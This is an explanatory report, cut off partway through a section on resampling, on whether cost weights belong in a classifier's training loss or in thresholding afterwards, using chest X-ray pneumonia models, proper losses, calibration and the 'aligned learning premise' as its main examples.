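# Why training an AI model on the costs people care about can make it worse by those costs

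## How a training loss is built from labelled examples and costs

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, card payments into fraudulent or legitimate, and chest X-rays into pneumonia or no pneumonia. To train one, engineers collect examples labelled with their classes, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program until its outputs on those examples are close to the labels. The procedure does this by reducing the training loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels.

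Most people who rely on a classifier consider some mistakes worse than others. A missed pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm inconveniences a healthy person. Engineers therefore often build the costs into the training loss, so that errors on pneumonia patients count for more. In *Misaligned by Design*, the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) report experiments in which models trained this way did worse by those same costs than models trained without them and adjusted for them afterwards. Their main case is a classifier that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia, which involves labelled examples, costs and a training loss.

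### From an X-ray to a probability

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. These values are the features, the classifier's only input. Autor and colleagues scaled each image to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 in total. Each training image also has a label, either 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia. A person may have assigned the label after looking at the image, or software may have derived it from something a person wrote. The images come from a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays, which the economists describe as "synthetically labeled" with up to fourteen diseases. About 3 in 1,000 training images were labelled as having pneumonia, a share called the base rate of the class.

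The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A neural network passes the features through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers, and outputs a probability, say 0.6 for pneumonia. Somebody then has to choose a rule, usually a cut-off, that turns the probability into a decision, such as "flag this patient" or "send this patient home". Much of the disagreement about costs is over whether they belong in the stage that produces the probability or the stage that turns it into a decision.

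The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a loss function as a function that takes a prediction and the true answer and returns a number, the loss for making that prediction when that answer is true. The training loss is the average of this number over the training examples. People ultimately want a small expected loss, which is the average over the whole population of patients the classifier will be used on. The lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) use the standard names, empirical risk for the training loss and expected risk for the expected loss.

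The average loss on the training examples can be very different from the expected loss. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes a function that memorises the training examples and answers arbitrarily on everything else. It makes no training errors but is useless on new examples. Engineers guard against this by setting some labelled examples aside. The X-ray experiments used 70% of the images for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation, which means checking progress during training. The average loss on the test images, which the model did not learn from, estimates the expected loss.

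### Why the loss does not count errors

Training uses gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats both steps many times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time. In a neural network, back-propagation calculates the slopes using the chain rule of calculus.

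The most natural loss would be the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes by scoring 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Gradient descent can't use this count because small changes to the parameters usually leave it unchanged. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the model gives a patient with pneumonia a probability of 0.30. If a small change to a parameter raises this to 0.31, the model still misses the patient, so the loss stays at 1 and its slope is zero. The loss changes only when the probability crosses 0.5, where it jumps. Bottou and colleagues consider it impractical to choose parameters by such a count for large problems. *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) adds that the count ignores the size of an error. For the pneumonia patient, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 are equally wrong.

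So engineers minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count or the cost that people care about. For classifiers the usual surrogate is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. With y for the label and p for the predicted probability of pneumonia:

cross-entropy = −[y·log p + (1−y)·log(1−p)]

For a patient with pneumonia, using natural logarithms, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.6 gives 0.51, and 0.01 gives 4.61. *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) gives 0.22 for the output of 0.6, which is the base-10 figure. Changing the base only rescales the loss.

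Most two-class networks end by converting a raw score z into a probability p = 1/(1+e^(−z)). The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the score is then p − y. For the pneumonia patient (y = 1), the slope at p = 0.30 is −0.70, so raising the score lowers the loss quickly. At p = 0.99 the slope is −0.01, and raising the score further can barely lower the loss.

### Strictly proper losses and calibration

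Cross-entropy is also lowest, on average, when the model outputs the true probability, which is important for the argument about costs. Suppose a model outputs the same probability p of pneumonia for a large group of patients because their X-rays look alike to it, and 80 in 100 of them have pneumonia. The true probability for the group is 0.8, and the average cross-entropy is −[0.8·log p + 0.2·log(1−p)]. This is 0.59 at p = 0.6, falls to its minimum of 0.50 at p = 0.8, then rises to 0.54 at p = 0.9 and 0.93 at p = 0.99. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) illustrates this property with the same 0.8 and 0.2.

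A loss is strictly proper when its expected value is lowest only if the model outputs the true probabilities. Cross-entropy and the squared error (y − p)² are both strictly proper. Under the zero-one loss with a cut-off of 0.5, outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected loss, because both lead a doctor to flag the whole group, which is wrong for 20 patients in 100. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this loss as proper but not strictly proper, because the true probability minimises the expected loss, but so does every other value on the same side of the cut-off.

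Unlike propriety, which is a property of losses, calibration is a property of predictions. Predictions are calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 X-rays a 0.4 probability of pneumonia, about 40 of them should show it. Calibrated predictions can still be worthless. In a population with a base rate of 0.003, a model that outputs 0.003 for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

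Minimising a strictly proper loss produces calibrated predictions if the model can represent the true probabilities and training finds them. Otherwise there is no guarantee, as *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small counterexample. It uses logistic regression, a simple model whose output has to follow an S-shaped curve, on data with one feature that runs from −3 to 3. The true probability is 0 when the feature is below −1, 0.5 when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. No S-shaped curve fits these steps, and the one with the lowest cross-entropy gives probabilities that do not match the frequencies of the outcomes. A model that cannot represent the true probabilities, whatever its parameters, is called misspecified. Among large networks trained on cross-entropy, Błasiok and colleagues note that recent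 image classifiers and language models are often surprisingly well calibrated, whereas the previous generation of image classifiers was not.

### Unequal costs and the 0.01 threshold

Up to this point a miss and a false alarm have counted alike. Autor and colleagues suppose instead that medical ethics makes a miss 99 times as costly:

| | Patient has pneumonia | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0 | 1 (false alarm) |
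| Do not flag | 99 (miss) | 0 |

Take a patient whose probability of pneumonia is q. Flagging costs 1 if the patient turns out to be healthy, so on average it costs 1 − q. Not flagging costs 99 if the patient turns out to be ill, so on average it costs 99q. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

1 − q ≤ 99q, that is, when q ≥ 1/(1+99) = 0.01

At q = 0.05 the average costs are 0.95 for flagging and 4.95 for not flagging. At q = 0.005 they are 0.995 and 0.495, so the doctor should not flag the patient. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the general rule that the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so $9,900 for a miss and $100 for a false alarm give the same threshold of 0.01.

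A threshold that low means flagging many people who are probably healthy, which is rational given the costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The bank declines it because of the costs, without changing its estimate of the probability of fraud.

The cost ratio sets this threshold. It does not set the ratio of false alarms to misses. The two are easy to confuse, and Autor and colleagues slip in their introduction, where they write that the loss should guide the machine to output false positives 99 times as often as false negatives. (Their theorems do not rely on the sentence.) How many errors of each kind occur depends on how well the model separates the patients. Here are three invented hospitals with 10,000 patients each, calibrated predictions and the same 0.01 threshold:

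| Probability for 1,000 patients | Probability for the other 9,000 | False alarms | Misses | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 9 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 980 | 9 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 500 | 81 | 6 |

A perfect classifier would make no errors of either kind. The figure of 99 applies only to patients exactly on the threshold, where there are 99 healthy people for every ill one. Trained networks follow the pattern in the table. When Ho and Wookey built a cost ratio of 20 to 1 into a loss, their networks averaged 127.2 false alarms and 16.1 misses, a ratio of about 8 to 1.

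### Two places to apply the costs

An engineer can train the model on plain cross-entropy and then apply the 0.01 threshold to the probabilities it outputs. Autor and colleagues call this adjustment after training "ex post weighting."

The alternative is weighted training, which changes the loss itself. The engineer multiplies the loss on each example by a cost weight that depends on its class, here w1 = 99 for pneumonia and w0 = 1 for no pneumonia:

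weighted loss = −[w1·y·log p + w0·(1−y)·log(1−p)]

An output of 0.6 now adds 50.6 to the loss if the patient has pneumonia and 0.92 if not. The weights can be amounts of money. Ho and Wookey imagine a disease for which a missed case costs $2,000 in later treatment and suffering, and a false alarm costs $100 for a retest. They use 2,000 and 100 as the weights.

Resampling has much the same effect without changing the loss function. Ling and Sheng describe the usual method, which keeps every example of the rare class and reduces the common class by the cost ratio. With 100 pneumonia images and 9,900 healthy ones, keeping one healthy image in 99 leaves 100 of each, but discards nearly all the healthy images. Including each pneumonia image 99 times instead keeps all the data, but the repetition encourages the model to memorise those images.

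In this recipe, costs and base rates are also interchangeable. Doubling the pneumonia cases in the training data has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. Engineers often balance a data set merely because one class is rare, without considering costs. But if pneumonia makes up 1% of the data, balancing the classes amounts to treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Autor and colleagues point out that weights of 99 to 1 could come from either a wish to balance the classes or a judgment about costs.

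Weighted training changes what the model's output means. For a group of patients with true probability q, the average weighted loss is −[w1·q·log p + w0·(1−q)·log(1−p)]. Setting its slope in p to zero gives the output at which the loss is lowest:

p = w1·q / (w1·q + w0·(1−q))

In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the odds of pneumonia by w1/w0, which is 99 here. For weights of 99 and 1 it works out as follows:

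| True probability q | Calculation | Output p | Flag at a cut-off of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.995) | 0.33 | no |
| 0.01 | 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.99) | 0.50 | on the line |
| 0.05 | 4.95 / (4.95 + 0.95) | 0.84 | yes |
| 0.5 | 49.5 / (49.5 + 0.5) | 0.99 | yes |

A model that minimises the weighted loss is therefore miscalibrated by design. Of the patients to whom it gives 0.84, only 5 in 100 have pneumonia. Its decisions are still right, because it gives 0.5 to patients whose true probability is 0.01. A weighted model with the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 therefore flags the same patients as an unweighted model with a cut-off of 0.01, provided that both have learned the true probabilities.

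To compare weighted and unweighted training, one can apply the formula to the unweighted model's outputs, compute the weighted loss of the result, and compare it with the weighted model's loss. Autor and colleagues did this with a version of the formula for any number of classes. If models learned the truth perfectly, the two losses would always be equal. Real models learn imperfectly, and what they learn can depend on the loss used to train them.

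### Three ways a loss can fail

Suppose a hospital trains its classifier on the weighted loss and is unhappy with the result. Quite different things may have gone wrong.

The model may do badly on its own training loss, meaning that its weighted loss on test images is higher than the same network could have reached another way, for instance by training without weights and then applying the formula. Autor and colleagues treat this as a failure of what they call internal alignment.

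A model can also do well on the loss and still make costly decisions. Decision utility is the value of the final flag-or-not decisions by the human's own costs (Autor and colleagues call it classification utility, and speak of external alignment). A smooth loss changes whenever the model's output changes, but the cost of decisions changes only when an output crosses the threshold. For a patient with pneumonia, under plain cross-entropy and the 0.01 threshold, raising the output from 0.02 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 3.91 to 0.11 and changes no decision. Lowering it from 0.011 to 0.009 adds only 0.2 to the loss, but turns a correct flag into a miss that costs 99.

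A model can also do well on both the loss and decision utility when the labels do not record what people meant. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* distinguishes a construct, such as mathematical ability, from the procedure that measures it, such as an exam. Here pneumonia is the construct and the label is the measurement. Software might assign the label whenever a doctor's report contains the word "pneumonia", even if the report rules it out. A classifier could then reproduce the labels perfectly, achieve the highest possible decision utility, and still flag the wrong patients. Scores computed from the same labels would not reveal these mistakes.

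A loss fails on its own terms when a model trained on it does badly on that same loss. Sometimes the phrase also means that the model's decisions are poor by the costs the loss was meant to express. It does not refer to faulty labels.

Researchers disagree about where in the process to account for what people want. Ho and Wookey start from the principle that the training loss should represent the end user's goal, including real-world costs. Elkan recommends learning probabilities from the unaltered training data and using the costs only when making decisions. Others would examine the labels first, arguing that no choice of loss can make up for labels that record the wrong thing.

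## The case for putting the costs into the training loss

Engineers in medical imaging often weight the training loss. Statisticians have defended the practice more carefully. They argue that because a limited model cannot be accurate everywhere, it should be accurate where errors are most likely to change decisions.

### How engineers choose the weights

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a 121-layer neural network to detect pneumonia in the same public collection of X-rays that Autor and colleagues later used. Their loss was a weighted cross-entropy, and they took the weights from the image counts. With P images labelled as pneumonia and N images without that label, the weights were

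w1 = N/(P+N) for pneumonia and w0 = P/(P+N) for no pneumonia

*Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) puts the share of pneumonia images at 1.27%, compared with 0.3% in the training data of Autor and colleagues. With a share of 1.27%, the weights were about 0.987 and 0.013, a ratio of 78 to 1. Rajpurkar and colleagues do not explain why they chose these weights, or why they switched to an unweighted loss when they extended CheXNet to all fourteen diseases in the collection.

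The network's successor, CheXNeXt, used the weights again. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared it with nine radiologists. CheXNeXt looks for all fourteen diseases, and its designers computed a weight for each from how common it was in the training images. After training, they chose the cut-off for each disease that gave the highest F1 score, which combines the share of flagged patients who have the disease with the share of patients with the disease who are flagged.

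The most visible effect of the weights is to inflate the network's outputs. This inflation keeps the patients in the same order, so a cut-off chosen in this way moves up with the outputs and cancels the effect. If the weights helped CheXNeXt's decisions, they must have done so by changing what the network learned about X-rays.

Other engineers adopted the recipe, including Mangal and colleagues (2020), who cite CheXNet as the source of the loss in *CovidAID*, their COVID-19 detector. Inverse-frequency weighting is closely related. It sets the weight of a class to the number of training examples divided by the number of classes times the size of that class. With 100 pneumonia images and 9,900 healthy ones, the weights are 50 and 0.505, a ratio of 99 to 1, which is the same ratio the CheXNet formula gives for these images.

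Inverse-frequency weights appear in *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), for dental X-rays, and in *Biological Sex Determination in Cadavers Using Deep Learning Algorithms* (2026), for CT scans. *ReclAIm* (2025), a system of AI agents that monitors and corrects medical-imaging models, includes them as a ready-made setting. *DAL* (2026) recomputes them for every batch of skin or eye images and calls this kind of class weighting standard. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) also lists a milder version, which divides by the square root of the class size and gives a ratio of about 10 to 1 for the same 10,000 images.

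A weighted model with a cut-off of 0.5 flags patients whose true probability of disease is above w0/(w0+w1). With inverse-frequency weights for two classes, this fraction equals the base rate, so the model flags everyone whose risk is above average, whether the disease is mild or fatal.

Ho and Wookey instead base the weights on the consequences of errors. They want experts in the field to estimate what each kind of error costs, and engineers to change the weights only if the estimates or the world change. They tested their weights of 2,000 and 100 on images of handwritten digits, treating one digit as the rare disease. Networks trained on plain cross-entropy cost an average of $5.78 per test image at a cut-off of 0.5. Moving the cut-off to maximise F1 reduced this to $4.11, and networks trained on the weighted loss averaged $2.81.

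However, neither comparison used the cut-off that the costs imply, 100/2,100 or about 0.048. The experiment shows that ignoring the costs increased the total cost, but not that the costs had to be in the training loss.

### Rare classes and unequal costs

Engineers weight the training loss for two reasons. The first is that a model can ignore a rare class and still have a low error rate. Vinciotti and Hand (2003), in *Scorecard construction with unbalanced class sizes*, describe this problem for banks. If 0.1% of card transactions are fraudulent, a program that calls every transaction legitimate is wrong only 0.1% of the time but catches no fraud. The second reason, which comes from designers of neural networks, is that the common class contributes most of the gradient during training. *DAL* justifies its weights as a way to balance these contributions.

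The other motive is that some errors are worse than others. Vinciotti and Hand see this as the real problem with the useless fraud detector. Counting errors gives a missed fraud the same weight as an unnecessary phone call to a customer, which would be a mistake even if fraud were common.

The two motives merge easily because fraud and serious disease are both rare and costly to miss, so either motive seems to justify a larger weight on the rare class. Caplin and colleagues interpret CheXNeXt's weights as serving both motives, although its designers mention only how common each disease was. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025), which uses data from emergency and critical care, gives both reasons: the training data underrepresent the rare classes and do not reflect each class's clinical importance.

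Vinciotti and Hand warn that engineers who equalise the class sizes confuse the difference in size with the difference in severity, when the two "need have no relationship at all." In the dental classifier's data, for example, root canal treatments were about four times as common as caries, so caries received about four times the weight. The weight would be the same whether or not overlooking caries is four times as bad. In the CT scans of cadavers, male bodies outnumbered female ones, so the weights made errors on female bodies count for more, without any claim that those errors do more harm.

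The case for weighted training is strongest when the weights come from the costs. Inverse-frequency weights reflect what people care about only if the ratio of class sizes happens to match the ratio of costs.

### Where a limited model should be accurate

Vinciotti and Hand concede that adjusting after training is probably the most natural approach, and that it works when the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. But they argue that one can seldom be confident the model is that flexible, especially in banking, where lenders want simple scores they can interpret.

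Suppose a bank scores applicants on income and debt. On a chart of income against debt, applicants with the same probability of default lie along a contour. In logistic regression, the standard method, these contours are always parallel straight lines. If the true 5% contour runs at a different angle from the true 50% contour, the model can't match both, and the angle it fits depends on all the applicants in the data. But a bank that rejects everyone above 5% uses only the 5% contour, and the model with the best overall fit may get that contour wrong.

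They therefore propose a "local" method. The bank fits a model, finds its threshold contour, gives more weight to the applicants close to it and fits the model again, repeating if necessary. In their view, applicants far from the contour are at best irrelevant to the decision and at worst misleading. They report that the local method outperformed standard methods in their experiments, which they illustrate with real banking data.

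An applicant's weight in the local method depends on how close their estimated probability is to the threshold, whereas an image's weight in CheXNet depends only on its label.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, generalize the local method. They draw on an older theorem that every proper loss is a weighted sum of decision costs, one for each possible threshold c between 0 and 1. At threshold c, a miss costs 1 − c and a false alarm costs c. For the doctor's threshold of 0.01, these costs are 0.99 and 0.01, a ratio of 99 to 1. A proper loss is therefore defined by the weight it gives each threshold.

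For cross-entropy, the emphasis at threshold c is 1/(c(1−c)), which is 4 at 0.5 and 101 at both 0.01 and 0.99. Cross-entropy therefore puts much of its emphasis on accuracy at thresholds that a doctor screening for pneumonia would never use. Buja and colleagues recommend "tailoring" the loss by moving the emphasis towards the threshold that people will use, and they show that Hand and Vinciotti's local method does this. A tailored loss can still be strictly proper, so tailoring affects only which errors a limited model makes.

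Class weights also move the emphasis, though less precisely. If one converts the weighted model's outputs back to ordinary probabilities, a short calculation shows that the weights multiply cross-entropy's emphasis at threshold c by

w1·w0 / (w1·c + w0·(1−c))

With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, this factor is 0.5 at a threshold of 0.01 and 0.02 at a threshold of 0.5. Plain cross-entropy puts about 25 times as much emphasis on the threshold of 0.01 as on 0.5, and weighted cross-entropy puts about 640 times as much. The factor keeps rising as c falls below 0.01, so the weights emphasise low thresholds in general rather than the doctor's threshold in particular.

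Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help most with models that have a substantial bias, such as linear ones, and less with flexible models. That makes the argument harder to apply to X-rays, since each network in CheXNeXt has nearly 7 million parameters. A defender could reply that flexible networks have limits too. If 1.27% of 112,120 images show pneumonia, the network has only about 1,400 examples of it to learn from, and engineers stop training early to prevent the network from memorising them. Experiments would have to show whether such limits have the same effect as logistic regression's restriction to straight boundaries.

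The same reasoning appears in Bayesian statistics. In principle, a Bayesian keeps beliefs and costs separate, first computing the probability of every possible state of the world given the data, then choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. The exact calculation often requires too much computation, so statisticians use an approximation. Two approximations can be equally close to the exact answer overall and still lead to decisions of very different quality. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani therefore argued in 2011 that the costs should guide the choice of approximation, an approach they called loss-calibrated inference.

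Decision-focused learning extends the idea to decisions more complicated than flagging a patient. A delivery company, for instance, predicts the travel time on every road and then computes the fastest route. An error on a road that no sensible route would use costs the company nothing. Elmachtoub and Grigas, in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define a loss that measures how much longer the chosen route takes than the route that was actually fastest. Like the error count, this loss changes in jumps, so they train on a surrogate that is easier to minimise.

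### A two-feature example

This example uses a hypothetical clinic with numbers invented for this report. The clinic has 10,000 patients, split equally between a high-risk group and a low-risk group, and uses the 99-to-1 costs and the 0.01 threshold. In the high-risk group, the probability of pneumonia is 0.3 for half the patients and 0.7 for the other half, depending on feature A. In the low-risk group, it is 0.002 for half and 0.02 for the other half, depending on feature B. The model knows which group a patient is in and may use one more feature, either A or B.

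Without A, the model's best option in the high-risk group is to output 0.5 for everyone, which gives an average cross-entropy of 0.693. With A, it can output 0.3 and 0.7, and the average falls to 0.611. In the low-risk group, B lowers the average much less, from 0.061 to 0.056. The table gives the improvement from each feature, averaged over the patients in the group it applies to. The weighted loss uses weights of 0.99 and 0.01.

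| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities it separates | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.002 and 0.02 |
| Fall in plain cross-entropy | 0.082 | 0.004 |
| Fall in weighted loss | 0.0017 | 0.0023 |
| Fall in the cost of decisions | 0 | 0.40 |

Training on plain cross-entropy selects A by a wide margin, but A changes no decision, because the doctor flags patients at both 0.3 and 0.7. Without B, the model gives everyone in the low-risk group the average probability of 0.011, just above the threshold, and the doctor flags all 5,000. With B, the doctor can send home the 2,500 patients at 0.002. The clinic then avoids 2,495 false alarms and misses 5 cases of pneumonia. Each missed case counts as much as 99 false alarms, so the clinic saves 2,495 − 495 = 2,000 cost units.

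The weighted loss selects B because A improves decisions only for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, which that loss gives little weight. B improves them only for thresholds between 0.002 and 0.02.

The strongest argument for training on the costs is that adjustment after training cannot repair a wrong choice of what to learn. A model that learned A outputs 0.011 for every patient in the low-risk group. A formula or a new threshold can change what happens to all of them together, but it cannot separate patients whose risk is 0.002 from those whose risk is 0.02, because the model never learned the difference.

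B's margin over A in the weighted loss is narrow, though. If A separated probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, it would reduce the weighted loss by 0.0027, more than B does, and weighted training would select A even though A still changed no decision. Training with a loss tailored as Buja and colleagues suggest, with nearly all its emphasis close to 0.01, would select B in both cases. The limited-accuracy argument therefore supports a tailored loss more strongly than it supports the class weights most of these medical classifiers use.

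### The aligned learning premise

Autor and colleagues call the belief behind weighted training the "aligned learning premise". This is the belief that training a model on the human's objective makes it perform better by that objective, because the objective then influences what the model learns. Ho and Wookey rely on this premise when they criticise training a network for accuracy and adjusting it afterwards for another goal. They argue that this procedure does not let the network's parameters adapt to the real goal.

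According to Caplin and colleagues, the case for training on the true costs requires that the set of things an algorithm can learn is fixed by its capabilities and does not depend on the loss. Training selects from this set whatever is best for the loss it is given. They compare this to a factory with a fixed technology, which can make more of one product only by making less of another. When prices change, the factory moves to a different mix, and the owner does best by giving the manager the true prices. In the same way, an engineer would do best by giving the algorithm the true costs.

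If this picture is right, the premise follows directly for the weighted loss. Weighted training returns the model with the lowest weighted loss in the set, so an unweighted model adjusted after training cannot do better on that loss, provided the adjusted model is also in the set. For a two-class network it normally is, because multiplying the odds of pneumonia by 99 adds the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, to the raw score, and the final layer usually has a constant term that can be increased by that amount.

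The step depends on three conditions. Training must be able to reach the same set of models whichever loss the engineer uses. It must also find the best model in that set, or at least come equally close under either loss. Gradient descent on a large network guarantees neither, because the loss determines the slopes that direct the search. The third condition is that the model that does best on the training images also does best on new patients.

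Better decisions also require that a lower weighted loss result in a lower cost of decisions. That condition fails in the clinic with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, where training works perfectly but still selects the useless feature.

Caplin and colleagues point out that the fixed-set picture can be tested. If it is right, a network trained on one loss should never do worse on that loss than a network trained on another, once both networks' outputs have been converted to suit the first loss. This did not hold for their own X-ray networks.

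## The case for learning probabilities first and applying costs afterwards

Adjusting for costs after training means using the model's probabilities to choose the option with the lowest average cost. Elkan stated this rule for any number of classes. The 0.01 threshold for pneumonia comes from applying it to two options. With three or more classes there is no single threshold, but the rule still works.

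### One model for any costs

Suppose a hospital runs short of follow-up scans and decides that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 99 times. The threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.05. If the hospital's model outputs probabilities, the staff change one number. If engineers trained the model with weights of 99 to 1, they have to retrain it or undo the weights' effect on its outputs before applying the new threshold.

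Margineantu's *Class Probability Estimation and Cost-Sensitive Classification Decisions* (2002) described estimating probabilities and then applying the costs as one of the most efficient ways to handle errors with unequal costs. Autor and colleagues credit him with observing that a single trained model then works for any set of costs. They contrast this with MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999. MetaCost uses the lowest-cost rule to relabel the training examples and trains a final classifier on the new labels, so every change in the costs requires new training.

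Costs can also differ from one case to the next. In Elkan's card-payment example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and one that approves a legitimate payment earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which he values at a loss of $20. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, because it may prevent more fraud and lead to an arrest. For a payment of x dollars, the bank does best to refuse when the probability of fraud is at least

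(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

This threshold is 0.40 for a $10 payment, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000. One accurate probability of fraud is enough for all three decisions, but a pair of class weights fixes only one threshold. Engineers can weight each training example separately, but then they have to know the costs when they train the model.

In medicine, the right threshold may depend on the patient. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that clinical staff should be able to choose a threshold that suits the healthcare system and the patient's values. They can do so only if the model's predicted probabilities match the actual risks.

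Elkan's second reason for leaving the training data alone was that rebalancing it would have little effect on Bayesian classifiers or decision trees. A Bayesian classifier learns a separate description of each class and combines the descriptions with the class frequencies, so rebalancing changes only the estimated base rates. A decision tree divides the examples by one feature at a time, choosing the feature that best separates the classes. Elkan proved that under one criterion for "best", which Kearns and Mansour had suggested, changing the base rate never changes the choice of feature. He expected only small effects under other criteria.

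The exception was pruning, the stage that removes branches from a finished tree. When one class is rare, standard pruning often removes every branch and leaves a tree that assigns all examples to the common class. Elkan proposed leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing its probabilities.

His recommendation covers only these two kinds of classifier. A neural network uses the same layers for all classes rather than a separate description for each. The loss on every example shapes those layers, so weighting the examples could change what the network learns.

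### What a perfect weighted model would output

Autor and colleagues work out what a model should output under any set of human values, for any number of classes. Their Theorem 1 uses utilities in place of costs. Write u(a, y) for the value of giving answer a when the true class is y, and q(y) for the true probability of class y. The expected utility of answer a is then

U(a) = Σ q(y)·u(a, y), summed over the classes y

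Their utility-weighted loss starts from a strictly proper loss such as cross-entropy. Let ℓ(p, a) be the ordinary loss of a prediction p when the label is a. If the true class is y, the utility-weighted loss is

Σ u(a, y)·ℓ(p, a), summed over the answers a

Class weights are the special case in which only the correct answer has any value, so all the terms except one are zero and the usual weighted loss remains. The general version can also give partial credit for a wrong answer, such as when a doctor confuses two diseases that need similar treatment.

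The theorem requires that no utility is negative and that every class has at least one answer with a positive utility. The prediction with the lowest expected loss then gives each class the probability

p(a) = U(a) / (sum of U over all classes)

and no other prediction does as well. The proof is short:

1. Average the utility-weighted loss over the true classes. This gives a double sum of q(y)·u(a, y)·ℓ(p, a).
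2. Add up over y first. Since ℓ(p, a) does not depend on y, what remains is the sum of U(a)·ℓ(p, a) over the answers.
3. Divide by the total of the U(a), which is positive. Dividing by a positive constant does not move the minimum. The coefficients are now U(a)/total, which are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a set of probabilities.
4. The expression is therefore the expected ordinary loss in an imaginary population where class a has probability U(a)/total. Because the ordinary loss is strictly proper, it is lowest only when the prediction equals those probabilities.

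A model that reaches this minimum gives its highest output to the class with the highest expected utility, so its top class is the right choice. An engineer who trains without weights gets q instead, computes each U(a) from it and chooses the same class. So if the model learns the true probabilities, the two methods agree for any number of classes, as they did for two.

The theorem therefore shows that the weights shift decisions correctly, but that a model that has learned everything does not need them. This is not evidence against weighted training, but an argument for it has to show that the weights improve what an imperfect model learns.

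### Recovering the probabilities from a weighted model

The formula also works backwards. With class weights, one divides each output by the weight of its class and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q(y) = (p(y)/w(y)) / (sum of p/w over all classes)

Take an invented patient who may have pneumonia, a collapsed lung or neither, with weights of 20, 5 and 1:

| | Pneumonia | Collapsed lung | No disease |
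|---|---|---|---|
| True probability q | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Weight × q (expected utility) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Weighted model's output (divide by 3.7) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Output ÷ weight | 0.027 | 0.054 | 0.189 |
| Recovered probability (divide by 0.270) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Pneumonia is the best answer even though "no disease" is seven times as likely. Someone who read the 0.54 as a probability would think pneumonia was more than five times as likely as it is.

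The size of the error matters in practice because the medical literature includes such models. The systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* lists a suicide model whose developers weighted people who died by suicide at 124/125 and everyone else at 1/125. With these weights, the formula converts an output of 0.5 to a risk of 0.008.

With partial credit, the probabilities can be recovered from the model's output if the matrix of utilities has an inverse, but sometimes it doesn't. Suppose two kinds of pneumonia need the same treatment, so naming either one earns full credit for both. A patient with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 for the two kinds has the same expected utilities as a patient with 0.3 and 0.1, so a model trained on these utilities gives both patients the same output. If a drug later becomes available for only one kind, doctors can't tell from the output which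 patient is more likely to need it. An unweighted model would have given the two patients different outputs.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested the two-class version on the X-ray collection. They used pneumonia weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, with the two class weights summing to 1. For each setting, they trained 400 networks on different splits of the data, then averaged each image's scores from the 80 networks that had it in their test sets. The averages matched the observed frequencies of pneumonia only at 0.5, where the classes are weighted equally. At 0.9 and 0.99, they were too high by close to the amount the theory predicts, and the formula corrected them.

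Caplin and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging probably helped, because single networks tend to give extreme probabilities and averaging moderates them. A hospital that runs only one weighted network cannot assume that the formula alone will restore calibration.

### Rebalancing in clinical prediction models

Van den Goorbergh's team of medical statisticians tested a related practice, resampling the training data until the classes are equal in size, and compared three ways of doing it. Undersampling discards examples of the common class, and oversampling duplicates examples of the rare one. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial patients by interpolating between real ones in the rare class.

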